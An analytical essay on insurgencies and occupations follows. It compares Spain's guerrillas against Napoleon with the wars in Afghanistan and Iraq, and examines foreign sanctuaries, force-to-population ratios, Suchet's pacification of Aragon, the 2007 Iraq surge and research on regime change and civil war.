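Napoleon's decision to invade Russia helped the allies as much as any shipment of muskets. He withdrew about 70,000 men from Spain at the end of 1811 to prepare for the invasion. Joes puts French losses in Russia at about 210,000, not counting those of Napoleon's allies. Early in 1813 Napoleon took more troops from Spain to rebuild his army. The Spanish had not arranged the invasion, but they benefited from it because they were still fighting.

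### Did the guerrillas help or harm the allies?

The usual account, which Esdaile summarises and then questions in *The Spanish Guerrillas in the Peninsular War*, is that the guerrillas kept the French spread out, so Wellington could beat them one army at a time, while Wellington kept the French from turning all their forces on the guerrillas. National pride has long affected this debate. Swenson notes in *The Peninsular War (1808-1814) vs. Spanish War of Independence* that British historians have tended to credit Wellington, and Spanish historians the guerrillas. William Napier, an early British historian of the war, said in 1828 that he was writing to combat the Spanish version.

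Esdaile goes beyond the British account, arguing that from the end of 1808 to the beginning of 1812 the guerrillas probably did the allied cause more harm than good. They drew men away from Spain's regular armies, and every defeat of those armies freed French troops to attack the bands and then Wellington. According to Lafon's summary of his evidence, the bands could do little against large columns or fortified posts, and their leaders fought each other, as the Marquis of Barriolucio and a rival named Colmenares did in 1809. The bands of Aragon and Castile also failed to stop Suchet taking Valencia in January 1812. Esdaile thinks more highly of generals such as Ballesteros, who used regular soldiers for similar raids.

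Scotti Douglas replies with figures for French losses and deployments. Auguste Bigarré, Joseph's aide-de-camp, claimed that guerrillas killed a hundred men a day, or 180,000 in five years. The historian Jean Sarramon, counting much more carefully, found 15,888 French losses to guerrillas between May 1811 and the end of June 1812. At that rate, the French would have lost about 68,000 men to guerrillas in five years, far fewer than Bigarré claimed but more than the usual estimate of 45,000 lost to Wellington's army. Scotti Douglas also cites 90,000 men guarding the routes to France at the end of 1811, and a sickness rate 20 percent higher than elsewhere in Europe, which he attributes to poor food. He thinks the guerrillas' greatest success was denying the French supplies.

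These figures show that the guerrillas did the French considerable harm, but they don't settle Esdaile's question of whether the same men would have done more in the army. Dugan thinks they would not have, because about 100,000 Spanish regulars collapsed within six months in 1808, while fewer than 50,000 guerrillas later inflicted nearly 200,000 casualties. But this comparison relies on Bigarré's number, and the guerrillas had Wellington's army to distract the French.

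The record of the Spanish armies is better evidence against Esdaile. At Ocaña in November 1809, a French army of about 34,000 destroyed a Spanish one of more than 50,000, so a shortage of men was not the main problem there. Many guerrillas might also have been unwilling to serve as regulars. Ronald Fraser, whose book *Napoleon's Cursed War* was reviewed in Reviews in History, compiled a database of 751 guerrillas and found that small farmers were the largest social group among them. Small farmers were most numerous in the north, where the biggest bands operated. A farmer who fought to protect his fields might well have deserted from an army that marched him to Andalusia.

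In his reply to the review, Fraser also points out that Wellington did not enter the Spanish interior between December 1809 and May 1812. He thinks that without the guerrillas, resistance there might have given way to acceptance of French rule. Esdaile thinks the guerrillas did more harm than good in this same period. Fraser goes too far in calling them the only armed force available, since Spain still had about 70,000 regulars in the summer of 1811. Those regulars could also draw French troops away from Wellington. When Marmont sent more than 10,000 men east to help Suchet against Blake's army at Valencia, Wellington took advantage of their absence to capture the border fortress of Ciudad Rodrigo in January 1812.

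The traditional account therefore best fits 1812 and 1813, when Wellington was on the offensive and could take advantage of the French being spread out. For the earlier years, Esdaile has shown that the bands harmed their own side, but he has not shown that the Spanish army would have stopped losing if the bands' men had served in it.

### Bases across a border

Wellington's army could defend its refuge in Portugal, but insurgents without such an army often rely on a border that the occupier is reluctant to cross. The North Texan, a university magazine, reports that the political scientist Idean Salehyan found that most rebel organisations since 1945 had operated from neighbouring countries. This work became *Rebels Without Borders* (Salehyan, 2009), which argues that supposedly internal wars often extend across borders.

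Salehyan's *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict* (2010) describes three difficulties that a foreign sanctuary causes for a government fighting insurgents. Attacking the sanctuary risks a clash with the host state. The government has few informers there and cannot patrol. Even a successful raid has little lasting effect, because the government cannot stay to police and administer the area. A sanctuary also makes a settlement harder to reach, because the government cannot easily check whether fighters abroad have disarmed, which worsens the commitment problem.

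*Transnational Rebels* (Salehyan, 2007) supports this with statistics on civil conflicts from 1951 to 1999, which lasted longer when rebels had bases abroad. It also found that weak or hostile neighbours and refugee communities contributed to rebellion. Part of the link between foreign bases and duration may exist because longer rebellions have more time to find a base abroad.

Occupiers and governments can sometimes persuade the host country to act against the rebels. In December 2003 Bhutan's army attacked about 3,000 Indian rebels in some 30 camps, while Indian troops waited on the border to catch those who fled. Within about a month the operation had killed or captured more than 650 of them. Such cooperation is rare. Salehyan's 2010 study lists 41 pairs of neighbouring countries in which one hosted the other's rebels. There were threats or fighting between the two states in 24 pairs,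 cooperation in six and neither in eleven. In many of the 24, the host was helping the rebels because the two governments were already enemies.

Sponsoring rebels costs less than invading a rival, but the sponsor gives up some control over the war. Salehyan examines this trade-off in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*. Pakistan experienced this loss of control when militants allied with the Afghan Taliban turned on the Pakistani state and seized territory in its north-west.

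### Pakistan and the Taliban

Pakistan's support for the Taliban is well attested but hard to document in detail. Its main intelligence service, the ISI, worked through undercover agents, contractors and retired officers. Taliban fighters were careful about what they told interviewers, so outsiders got only glimpses of the arrangement, according to *Unbeatable*. Farrell nevertheless concludes that Pakistan was the Taliban's most important source of money, training and military supplies. He cites the journalist Steve Coll, who reported that by 2008 the American military believed the Pakistani army was supporting Taliban units during training, deployment and rest. Coll also reported that Pakistani border troops fired on American posts to cover Taliban crossings.

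Some evidence came from senior officials speaking publicly. In 2011 Admiral Mike Mullen, then America's top military officer, called the Haqqani network "a veritable arm" of the ISI. Pakistan denied it, but in 2015 Pervez Musharraf, who had ruled the country until 2008, told *The Guardian* that the ISI had cultivated the Taliban after 2001 to counter Indian influence in Afghanistan.

The Americans could not treat Pakistan simply as an enemy, because many of their supplies passed through it, it had nuclear weapons, and it was fighting some jihadist groups itself. After American aircraft killed 24 Pakistani soldiers in November 2011, Pakistan closed the supply routes to NATO for seven months. American drones struck the tribal areas hundreds of times, but the first known strike in Balochistan, the province that includes Quetta, came only in 2016, when it killed Mansur. By then the Taliban's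 leaders had worked from the province for more than a decade.

Farrell argues that sanctuary alone cannot explain the Taliban's recovery. The Taliban also had the networks and village ties described earlier, and they learned from defeat. In 2006 and 2007 they attacked British outposts in Helmand much as a conventional army would, and British intelligence estimated their dead in the thousands. In October 2008 they attacked the provincial capital with 300 men and lost about half of them. They increasingly turned to roadside bombs, and troops in Helmand went from finding about 100 a month in late 2008 to 700 in March 2010. When foreign armies brought in better detectors, the Taliban made bombs with less metal. In 2010 their military commission ordered units to avoid direct combat.

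This is strong evidence that the Taliban made good use of what they had, but weaker evidence that they could have managed without Pakistan. The fertiliser for the bombs and many of the trainers came from Pakistan, and Pakistani money helped the Peshawar council push its reforms through. The 282 Taliban members Farrell's team interviewed spoke much more freely about their own cleverness than about the ISI, so the interviews would tend to understate foreign help. Farrell thought in 2018 that the United States would still face a capable insurgency if Pakistan withdrew its support, but Pakistan never did, so nobody could test this. A movement with the same village ties but with leaders hiding in Afghanistan would probably have survived in some districts, though it is harder to see how it could have run a national war for two decades.

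### Syria, Iran and Iraq's insurgents

The Sunni insurgents in Iraq had no sponsor comparable to Pakistan. Syria's government, fearing the Americans might overthrow it next, let foreign volunteers travel through Damascus to the border. It also sheltered former Iraqi Baathists who sent money and instructions home. In 2008 American forces in helicopters raided a Syrian border village to kill a man who organised the volunteers' crossings.

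Personnel files that American troops found near Sinjar, in northern Iraq, describe about 600 foreigners who joined al-Qaeda in Iraq's umbrella organisation, mostly through Syria, over roughly a year. In a 2007 analysis of the files, Joseph Felter and Brian Fishman, of the US military academy at West Point, found that Saudis were the largest group. More than half of the recruits whose intended role was recorded had come to be suicide bombers.

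That is about 50 recruits a month, a tenth of the lowest positive estimate of what the whole insurgency needed in 2004. The comparison is rough because the files cover only one organisation and a later year. But it suggests that foreigners mattered mainly for their bombings, many of them against Shia civilians, rather than for their numbers.

Iraqis could supply most of the rest themselves. Looted depots provided explosives, and the dissolution of the army had left many trained men without work. In November 2006 *The New York Times* reported an American government estimate that insurgents and other armed groups were raising $70 million to $200 million a year from oil smuggling, kidnapping and other crimes. Even if the lower figure is too high, they did not need money from a foreign government. They also had sanctuaries inside Iraq, most openly in Fallujah, which they held for much of 2004.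 Insurgents needed less outside help because the occupier had left so many of these resources available to them.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq had no foreign army behind it and no state willing to rebuild it, which mattered more once the tribes of Anbar turned against it. The Syrian civil war later gave the group a sanctuary that Syria's government had not intended to offer. Its successor, Islamic State, held the Syrian city of Raqqa by January 2014, five months before it took Mosul. This fits Salehyan's finding that weak neighbours, as well as hostile ones, can help rebels.

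Iran gave Shia militias more direct support. Its Quds Force, the branch of the Revolutionary Guards that works abroad, trained fighters and supplied bombs that could pierce armoured vehicles. In 2019 the US Defense Department attributed at least 603 American deaths in Iraq to Iranian-backed militants. But Iran also had close allies in the new Iraqi government, including the Supreme Council for the Islamic Revolution in Iraq, which it had sheltered in Saddam's time. Iran wanted to wear down the Americans without bringing down a Shia-led state. When Sadr's militia fought the Iraqi army at Basra in March 2008, Iranian officials helped arrange a truce.

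### Survival and victory

Outside help improved insurgents' chances of survival but was not always necessary. Espoz's men survived for years in the mountains of Navarre, relying mostly on local taxes and captured muskets, and the Sunni insurgents in Iraq fought the Americans for more than eight years without a strong sponsor. Sanctuary probably mattered most to the Taliban in 2002 and 2003, when few of their men were fighting and almost any leader they lost would have been hard to replace. Wellington's army also protected guerrillas who never saw it, because it tied down French troops that could otherwise have hunted them.

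Outside forces contributed much more to victory in Spain than in Afghanistan. Fraser notes that Espoz knew the guerrillas could not expel the French alone, and it took a regular army to beat Joseph at Vitoria. Pakistan never sent an army like Wellington's to drive the Americans out. Farrell remarks that "insurgencies win by not losing", and Pakistan helped the Taliban do roughly that until the Americans chose to leave.

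Foreign support for governments could be just as decisive. In 2017, Iraqi forces with American air support retook Mosul from Islamic State, while militias backed by Iran fought the group nearby. In 2021, the Afghan army lost the foreign contractors who kept its own aircraft flying and most of its American air support, and the Taliban entered Kabul before the last American troops had left.

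## What it took to suppress resistance

Large forces were not always enough to suppress resistance. Planners tend to start with troop numbers, because an occupier can choose them before a war begins, and the usual rule is that keeping order takes about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. The French in Spain exceeded that figure and still failed to control much of the country. The Afghan government that fell in 2021 had about 300,000 soldiers and police on its books, several times the number of Taliban fighters. One French general did keep the hostile province of Aragon fairly quiet for about two years, and civilian deaths in Iraq fell by roughly 85 percent between 2006 and 2010, but resistance later returned in both places.

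### Twenty per thousand

The rule goes back to *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan 1995), by James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation. He argues that the force needed to keep order depends on a country's population, and hardly at all on the number of insurgents, because soldiers and police have to protect and watch people wherever they live. He cites Richard Clutterbuck, a British writer on the war in Malaya, who complained in 1966 of the "nonsense" people talked about how many soldiers one guerrilla ties down. If Clutterbuck was right, the ten-to-one rule that Joes applied to Spain is wrong to base the size of the force on the number of guerrillas.

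The size of the security force relative to the population varies widely in Quinlivan's examples. Ordinary American police forces have 2.3 officers per 1,000 people, and the American constabulary in occupied Germany had 2.2. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, and the United States used 6.6 in the Dominican Republic in 1965. Britain and its local allies reached 20 per 1,000 in two campaigns, with about 111,000 soldiers and police for 5.5 million people in Malaya in 1952 and about 32,000 for 1.6 million in Northern Ireland.

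Quinlivan offered these cases as illustrations and said that success required enough troops but that having them did not guarantee it. Later writers treated the figure as firmer. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016) credits him with concluding that success required 20 per 1,000, and the US military's 2006 counterinsurgency manual described 20 as a commonly accepted minimum. Quinlivan also used the figure as a standard in a 2003 essay quoted by OxBlog (2003), where he calculated that Iraq, with nearly 25 million people, would need 500,000 foreign troops, more than three times the number then in the country.

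The same calculation can be made for all three wars. Spain had about 10.5 million people in the 1797 census. For Iraq, *Time* (2003) gives 140,000 American troops in August 2003, and Downsizing Government's *Rightsizing U.S. Ground Forces* gives 170,300 at the peak in November 2007.

| | Inhabitants | Foreign troops | Per 1,000 inhabitants | Troops needed for 20 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, January 1810 | 10.5 million | 325,000 | 31 | 210,000 |
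| Afghanistan, 2002 | about 30 million | about 15,000 | 0.5 | 600,000 |
| Afghanistan, 2010 | about 30 million | 140,000 | 4.7 | 600,000 |
| Iraq, August 2003 | 25 million | 140,000 (US only) | 5.6 | 500,000 |
| Iraq, November 2007 | 27.5 million | 170,300 (US only) | 6.2 | 550,000 |

The French met the ratio in Spain only if the troops fighting the conventional war are counted. Joes sets aside 125,000 men for Wellington and Cádiz, which left the French with 200,000 for the rest of the country at their peak, or 19 per 1,000. With a total of 230,000, nearer their usual minimum, the same subtraction would have left 10 per 1,000.

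Afghanistan in 2002 fell far below the ratio by any count. Nobody had taken a full census, but even using some population estimates nearer 22 million would raise the figure only to 0.7 per 1,000. The new Afghan army was just starting to train its first battalions. Militias had many more men, but these included forces like Sherzai's, which were driving former Taliban back to war. By 2010 the Afghan army and police had about 260,000 people on paper, which brought the total to roughly 13 per 1,000.

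### Does the rule hold?

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested the rule in 2011 with data on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant did somewhat better, but he found no support for a threshold at 20. Some campaigns succeeded at ratios well below that, while others failed at ratios well above it. Troop numbers alone predicted the winner poorly.

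The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which does research for the Pentagon, reached a more encouraging result from 41 cases. It estimated a 50 percent chance of success at 16 per 1,000 and a 75 percent chance at 40. A straight line between these points gives an occupier that exactly meets the rule of 20 per 1,000 about a 54 percent chance. Doubling its force to 40 would add about 21 points. IDA counted indecisive wars as successes, which may explain part of its disagreement with Friedman.

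Researchers at the Dupuy Institute re-examined the ratio of government forces to insurgents, the measure that Clutterbuck dismissed. In 83 cases since the Second World War, governments with more than ten men for every insurgent nearly always won. The French in Spain had about six for every guerrilla in 1812, if they had 230,000 men and the list of 38,520 guerrillas is roughly right. But the ratio depends partly on how the war is going, because a government that is winning soon faces fewer insurgents, and its ratio rises even if it sends no more troops. A high ratio also failed to end the conflict in Northern Ireland quickly. Britain had about 50 soldiers and police for each of the IRA's 600 or so fighters, and the conflict still lasted for decades.

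All such studies have trouble separating cause from effect. Governments send more troops to harder wars, which makes troops look less useful than they are, but governments that send many troops also tend to be rich and determined, which makes troops look more useful. Friedman's result is strong evidence against treating 20 per 1,000 as a threshold for success, but it does not mean that 0.5 per 1,000 was enough for Afghanistan. With so few troops, the Americans could raid villages but not stay in them, so they could not protect informers or restrain allied militias.

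### Suchet's rule in Aragon

Suchet took command of the French corps in Aragon in May 1809. The census of 1788 counted 622,308 people there, so he would have needed about 12,400 men under Quinlivan's rule. By his own account, even after he had beaten Blake's army, he met obstacles to his authority everywhere except close to a few towns. He could not fight every band at once without emptying his garrisons, so he attacked them one at a time and relied on speed.

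Suchet first secured the roads. His troops got through to Jaca, which guarded the shortest route to France, and stocked it with ten months' worth of food. Rollet describes how Suchet then set up garrisons at Saragossa, Alcañiz, Huesca, Calatayud and Fraga. These protected convoys and gave his mobile columns places to rest and resupply. Troops also lodged among civilians, so they heard more about the guerrillas than they would have in isolated barracks.

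The columns combined light infantry with cavalry and light guns. In April 1811 Espoz y Mina entered Aragon from Navarre, and his men destroyed a detachment of 149 gendarmes near Sádaba. Suchet sent General Chlopicki after him with about 1,200 men. Chlopicki found him a week later and chased him back towards Navarre, and many of the guerrillas threw away their weapons as they fled. Suchet did not expect such pursuits to destroy a band, but he thought it was worth driving one further away even if his men could not catch it.

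Suchet also had to control his own army, which had fallen into disorder during the siege of Saragossa. He dismissed several officers for abuses and made others return what they had taken. The soldiers trained constantly and received their pay every five days. On campaign, each regiment had its own live cattle and had to keep two days' meat in reserve, so that soldiers couldn't use hunger as an excuse to plunder farms.

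Suchet left most of the administration to Spaniards. Mariano Domínguez, who had organised supplies for the defence of Saragossa, now ran the city for the French. The chief judge and the chief accountant kept their posts. Bishop Santander helped Suchet choose senior clergy and promised to keep anti-French preaching out of the churches. In return Suchet protected the clergy's incomes and repaired damaged churches, but he sent priests who preached resistance to prison in France. When Joseph's finance minister in Madrid demanded the gold and silver of Saragossa's most revered church, Nuestra Señora del Pilar, Suchet refused to give it up. His refusal pleased both the devout and the many Aragonese who resented Madrid.

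Money was the hardest part. In February 1810 Napoleon told Suchet that France would no longer pay for his corps. The soldiers' pay alone came to 8 million francs a year, and Aragon had never paid more than about 4 million in taxes before the war. That June Suchet imposed an extra levy of 3 million reales a month, or 36 million a year. This was about 58 reales for each person counted in 1788, while the old taxes had totalled about 26 a head. A private in Espoz's division would have needed nearly two months to earn 58 reales.

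Suchet tried to make the levy bearable by spending the money where he had raised it. Soldiers spent their pay in local markets, and the army bought cloth and equipment in Aragon for cash. Domínguez and the other officials could check claims against central accounts, and from 1811 the treasury had to publish its income and spending every month. Suchet ended the lottery and several state monopolies and repaired the Imperial Canal, which carried goods and irrigated the plain around Saragossa. In 1811 he felt able to cut the levy by 500,000 reales a month.

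Napoleon could still overrule Suchet. In September 1810 he ordered the burning of all British goods in Aragon. Suchet warned that this would ruin merchants who had only just started trading again, and proposed a 50 percent duty instead. Napoleon refused, and the goods were burned in Saragossa's public square.

Suchet says little in his memoirs about the violence that accompanied these measures. Rollet quotes the historian David Bell, who writes that Suchet's columns shot captured guerrillas and priests found with weapons, and that Suchet took hostages. The Aragonese therefore had reason to obey both because French demands for payment had become more predictable and because resistance remained very dangerous.

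### How far Aragon was pacified

Suchet says that by August 1811 he had collected more than 10 million francs in eighteen months and cleared fourteen months of overdue pay. By his account, many villages had asked for weapons to keep guerrillas out, others had asked for French garrisons, and peasants were hiding French stragglers from the guerrillas. He even claims that Saragossa, which once had 300 murders a year, went 16 or 18 months without one. He was defending his own record, and the murder figures deserve little weight. The tax receipts are more believable, because he had to pay an army and supply several sieges with them, but people may pay an occupier's taxes out of fear.

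In a letter he wrote at the time, he claimed less than in the memoirs. He told his superiors that he had not made the whole population submit, but had won enough supporters to divide opinion and break the secrecy that had kept the French from learning anything. This is more believable, because he needed only some of the Aragonese to inform on the bands.

A review of Don Alexander's *Rod of Iron*, a history of the French campaign in Aragon, broadly supports him. Alexander thinks Aragon was the most pacified province in Spain for a few years and that Suchet probably did as well as anyone could have. But he finds that Suchet never acknowledged how the guerrillas changed over time.

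Suchet's control showed signs of weakness well before his army left for Valencia. While he was besieging Lérida in the spring of 1810, guerrilla bands stopped his officials from collecting the regular taxes, which was one reason for the heavy levy in June. In February 1811 guerrillas surprised 50 Polish soldiers in a village near Belchite, and only two escaped. That spring, after the French retreated from Portugal, Suchet saw that the local effect of his victories was "fast diminishing".

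The loyalty of Suchet's Spanish troops was also uncertain. He had raised four companies of Aragonese infantry and two of gendarmes, and he praises their courage. But according to *Fortificazioni francesi in Spagna* (2015), 14 of these gendarmes nearly handed the fortress of Jaca to the insurgents on 13 June 1811. Losing Jaca would have cut his shortest road to France.

In September 1811 Suchet invaded Valencia on Napoleon's orders. The armies involved had about 70,000 men between them, but he had to leave so many in garrisons that he set out with only 26,000, according to History of War's *French invasion of Valencia, September 1811-January 1812*. General Blake, who was defending Valencia, hoped that guerrillas would overrun Aragon and force him to turn back. Two bands, led by Durán and El Empecinado, took Calatayud early in October. They left before a relief column arrived, came back after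 it had gone, and left again on 12 October. Four days later Espoz y Mina destroyed an Italian column of 800 men near Ayerbe.

These attacks did not save Valencia. Blake had underestimated the French garrison in Aragon, so Suchet could leave it to cope with them. But he still needed more men to surround the city, and late in the year he brought two divisions south. Valencia surrendered on 9 January 1812, and soon afterwards General Reille had to take 13,000 men back to Aragon to restore order. Reille's men alone amounted to about 21 per 1,000 inhabitants, but they did not restore Suchet's earlier control. The French also lost their Polish troops to the withdrawals for Russia. They gave up Saragossa in July 1813, after their defeat at Vitoria.

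Rollet argues that the campaigns in Catalonia and Valencia undermined Suchet's work in Aragon, and that Suchet should have finished pacifying the province first. He may be right that more troops would have kept Aragon quiet for longer. But scattered bands kept reforming in Valencia and Navarre, and Suchet could not stop that by staying in Aragon. Invading Valencia removed one of these refuges but weakened his garrisons. Navarre, where Espoz had his workshops, customs posts and recruits, remained outside Suchet's control. Suchet had made it harder for guerrillas to operate in Aragon, but he had not destroyed the organisations that could return there.

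### Why violence fell in Iraq in 2007

Iraq Body Count recorded about 29,500 civilian deaths in 2006, 26,000 in 2007 and 10,000 in 2008. Most of the decline came from the second half of 2007 onward. At least three things had changed by then, and people disagree about which was the main cause.

One was the surge of American troops that President Bush announced in January 2007. Troop numbers had risen by 38,800 by November. General David Petraeus, the new commander, also moved soldiers out of large bases into small posts in Baghdad's neighbourhoods, where they patrolled with Iraqi troops and built concrete walls around markets and whole districts.

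The Sunni Awakening, in which tribes and former insurgents changed sides, also helped suppress resistance in Iraq. Sheikh Abdul Sattar Abu Risha announced it in Ramadi, the capital of Anbar, in September 2006. American commanders made similar deals in other provinces, and the local guards who joined became known as the Sons of Iraq. At the peak there were about 100,000 of them, most paid about $300 a month, so their wages would have cost about $360 million a year.

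Finally, violence may have dropped because militias had finished separating Sunnis and Shias. After al-Qaeda in Iraq bombed a Shia shrine at Samarra in February 2006, militias drove Sunnis and Shias out of mixed districts, and well over a million people fled their homes. In 2008, John Agnew and colleagues supported this explanation with satellite images of Baghdad at night. The lights had dimmed most in mainly Sunni districts of the west and south-west, apparently because the inhabitants had left before many of the reinforcements arrived.

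In *Testing the Surge* (2012), Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared the three explanations, using a declassified American log of more than 190,000 violent incidents and interviews with 70 coalition officers and others who had taken part. From the interviews, they worked out when the Sons of Iraq began operating in each of 38 local areas, then matched those dates with the incident records. If reinforcements alone had caused the fall in violence, it should not have mattered much when the local Sunnis changed sides. Earlier attempts like the Awakening should also have succeeded if it had been enough by itself.

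They found that violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq appeared than before in 24 of the 38 areas. Without them, reinforcements seem to have reduced violence only slowly. But Sunni groups had tried to break with al-Qaeda before the surge. The Albu Mahal tribe fought it near the Syrian border in 2005 and had to flee. Later that year a committee of Anbar leaders turned against al-Qaeda, which broke up the committee by murdering several members. In both cases the Americans had too few troops nearby to protect their new allies.

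The explanation that violence fell because Sunnis and Shia had been separated fits the evidence worst. Militias that had taken over a district in Baghdad often used it as a base for attacking the next one, so the fighting moved instead of stopping. Shia militias still had large Sunni areas to attack when the violence fell. Separation also explains little of the decline in Anbar, which had always been overwhelmingly Sunni.

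Biddle and his co-authors conclude that the surge and the Awakening were both necessary. Troops made it safer for Sunni leaders to change sides, and the men who did so could identify fighters whom the Americans had failed to find. This is plausible given that the surge added about 1.4 soldiers per 1,000 Iraqis, while the Sons of Iraq, who already knew the area, added about 3.6 armed men per 1,000. IDA estimates that the total, including Iraq's army and police, reached about 20 per 1,000.

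The study is the best available test, but the Sons of Iraq did not start work at random dates. Local Sunnis may have been most willing to join where al-Qaeda was already weakening, and violence there might have fallen faster anyway. In 14 areas, violence did not fall faster after the Sons of Iraq appeared. The Awakening in Ramadi also began four months before Bush announced the surge, with the troops already there, so it is too strong to call the surge "necessary" in Anbar. That claim is more convincing for Baghdad and the country as a whole, where Sunni guards needed protection from Shia militias and the government as well as from al-Qaeda.

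### How the Islamic State of Iraq recovered

By the end of 2010, the Islamic State of Iraq, al-Qaeda's branch there, had lost most of its territory and many of its leaders. Civilian deaths had fallen to about 4,200 a year. But the group still had experienced men, some of them in prison, and it was collecting protection money from businesses in Mosul. Its members had also circulated a plan for surviving until the Americans left. Fighters were to fire nine bullets at Iraqis who worked with the government for every one they fired at Americans, and to win over tribes as the Americans had done.

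The Sons of Iraq were an obvious target. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki's government took over their pay in 2008 and 2009 and promised them jobs, a fifth of which would be in the security forces. By mid-2010 fewer than half had received any job. Police arrested some of their leaders for things they had done as insurgents. Craig Whiteside, who has studied the group's claims of responsibility, counted well over a thousand killings of Awakening members between 2009 and 2013. Each killing removed someone who knew the local insurgents by sight and showed others that helping the government could get them killed.

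Sunni politicians also lost influence in Baghdad. In the March 2010 election the Iraqiya alliance, which most Sunni voters supported, won 91 seats to 89 for Maliki's list, although the de-Baathification commission had barred some Iraqiya candidates. Maliki stayed in office after nine months of bargaining and gave his partners less power than he had promised. In December 2011, the day after the last American troops left, his government ordered the arrest of the Sunni vice-president, Tariq al-Hashimi. A raid on the Sunni finance minister's guards a year later set off months of protest in Anbar and other provinces. Soldiers killed dozens of people at a protest camp in Hawija in April 2013.

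Military pressure had also dropped, because the Americans took their special forces, surveillance aircraft and much of their intelligence work with them when they left. American and Iraqi officials estimated that the group grew from about 1,000 fighters to 2,500 in the year after the withdrawal. From July 2012 the group ran a campaign called "Breaking the Walls", which combined waves of car bombs with attacks on prisons. In July 2013 about 500 prisoners, many of them veterans, escaped from Abu Ghraib prison, a number equal to a fifth of the group's estimated strength the year before.

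Civilian deaths passed 9,800 in 2013. At the end of December Maliki sent forces to clear the main protest camp in Ramadi, and within days the group's fighters had entered that city and Fallujah. Six months later they took Mosul. Reuters reported that the government was supposed to have nearly 25,000 soldiers and police in the city but had 10,000 at best, because many had deserted or were paying their officers to let them stay at home.

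By 2012 Iraq's security forces had more than 800,000 people on their books, at least 25 for every 1,000 inhabitants, more than during the surge. But fewer of them came from Sunni areas or had the trust of people there, and in Mosul many were absent.

It is hard to say whether the loss of military pressure or the political exclusion of Sunnis contributed more to the group's recovery. The group was already growing before the Sunni protests began, which suggests that the American withdrawal and the war in Syria helped it. But about 140,000 American troops had failed to stop it growing between 2003 and 2006, when few Sunnis would work with them. A small American force might have slowed the recovery after 2011, especially by continuing raids and sharing intelligence. It is much less likely that such a force could have held Anbar or Mosul if the government had kept arresting the leaders whose followers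 had driven the insurgents out.

### Fewer attacks and the capacity to resume them

Attack figures show what insurgents are doing but are a poor guide to what they could do later. After two years of occupation, a hypothetical group of 10,000 fighters might have 2,000 dead, 3,000 in prison, 4,000 back home and 1,000 still fighting. Attacks might drop by 90 percent, and the occupier could reasonably say that the campaign had worked, but only the dead, a fifth of the group, would be gone for good. If half the prisoners and half the men at home returned, the group would have 4,500 active fighters without recruiting anyone.

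Removing that capacity means keeping the other 7,000 from returning to the fight and depriving the organisation of income, weapons and refuges. In Iraq, paying the Sons of Iraq was a start, because it gave former insurgents a living and a role in local security. But their safety depended on American officers and on a budget that the next government could cut, so the arrangement was more a truce with many local leaders than a settlement.

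Resistance in Northern Ireland took much longer to end, but it ended more completely. British forces contained the IRA for more than 25 years but did not destroy it. The IRA still had its weapons when its political allies accepted a peace agreement in 1998. The agreement gave both communities a share in government and led to the release of most paramilitary prisoners within two years. International inspectors reported in 2005 that the IRA had put its weapons beyond use. Some smaller groups kept fighting, but none became as strong as the IRA had been.

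An occupier that only suppresses violence has to keep soldiers in place for as long as the insurgents can recover. This takes far more soldiers than the ratio alone gives, because units need time to rest and retrain between tours. Quinlivan calculated in 2003 that keeping 500,000 foreign troops in Iraq, with each soldier serving there once every two years or so, would require a pool of 2.5 million soldiers. The active US Army and Marine Corps together had fewer than 700,000 people.

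## How often removing a regime leads to civil war

People study Spain, Afghanistan and Iraq because resistance there lasted for years. Cases chosen this way all include an insurgency, so they cannot be used to estimate how often one follows the fall of a government. They are also a poor guide to what causes insurgency. The invaders took the capital in all three wars, but the Allies also took Germany's capital in 1945, and no insurgency of any size followed there.

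Recent arguments about Iran have the same limit. *An Unlearned Lesson* (Jackson, 2026) compares the American and Israeli attack, which had not toppled the government by July, with five earlier attempts at regime change in the Middle East. Jackson chose those five because they show misjudgments that also seem to have shaped the 2026 war. They can show that planners repeat mistakes, but not how often regime change goes wrong. To measure that, researchers have to list every regime change in a period, including the quiet ones, and compare those countries with others whose governments no foreign power removed.

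### Defeat in war and broken institutions

Peic and Reiter (2010), in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, examined whether a civil war began in each country in each year. They counted a country as exposed to regime change for five years after a foreign power replaced its leader, and controlled for factors such as wealth, ethnic divisions and form of government.

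Peic and Reiter expected regime change to be most dangerous where it damaged the state's ability to reach its people through police, courts and tax offices. A war between states can do this, and so can replacing a country's political institutions along with its leader. They found that both were "virtually necessary" for a regime change to cause a civil war, though many countries experienced both and stayed at peace.

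According to an essay in E-International Relations, regime change after a war between states made civil war eight times more likely. If, for example, a country ordinarily has a 1.5 percent chance of civil war starting in any one year, its chance over five years is about 7 percent. At eight times the annual risk, or 12 percent, the chance over five years would be 1 − 0.88^5, or 47 percent, so peace would still hold slightly more often than not.

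Foreign powers have seldom removed a government after beating it in a war, so the estimate rests on few cases. Two of them are Afghanistan and Iraq, where Peic and Reiter date the civil wars to 2003 and 2004. The result therefore depends partly on wars that may not be typical. The finding about institutions is even less certain, because Peic and Reiter found no significant link with civil war when they used a different measure of institutional change.

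They also could not confirm that occupation troops make civil war more likely, although the *E-International Relations* essay calls foreign troops one of the strongest causes of insurgency. Both could be true, since troops may anger people but also deter them from fighting.

### New rulers and restored ones

Alexander Downes's book *Catastrophic Success* (2021) covers 120 regime changes between 1816 and 2008. In a short summary of the book, Downes (2022) reports that regime change more than doubled the probability of a civil war over the next ten years. The risk more than tripled where the foreign power only installed a new leader, usually an autocrat. It rose less where the foreign power also built new institutions, and did not rise where it restored the country's most recent ruler, for instance after a coup.

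Downes gives two reasons for the danger. An invasion may scatter the defeated army around the country, as in Iraq, or across a border, as in Afghanistan, which leaves the old leaders with fighters for an insurgency. The new ruler also has to satisfy both the foreign power and his own people, who often want different things. If he obeys the foreigners he risks a revolt, and if he defies them he risks losing their support. Karzai faced this choice over the Taliban's offer to surrender in December 2001. A restored ruler is usually in less danger because he had some following of his own before the foreigners arrived.

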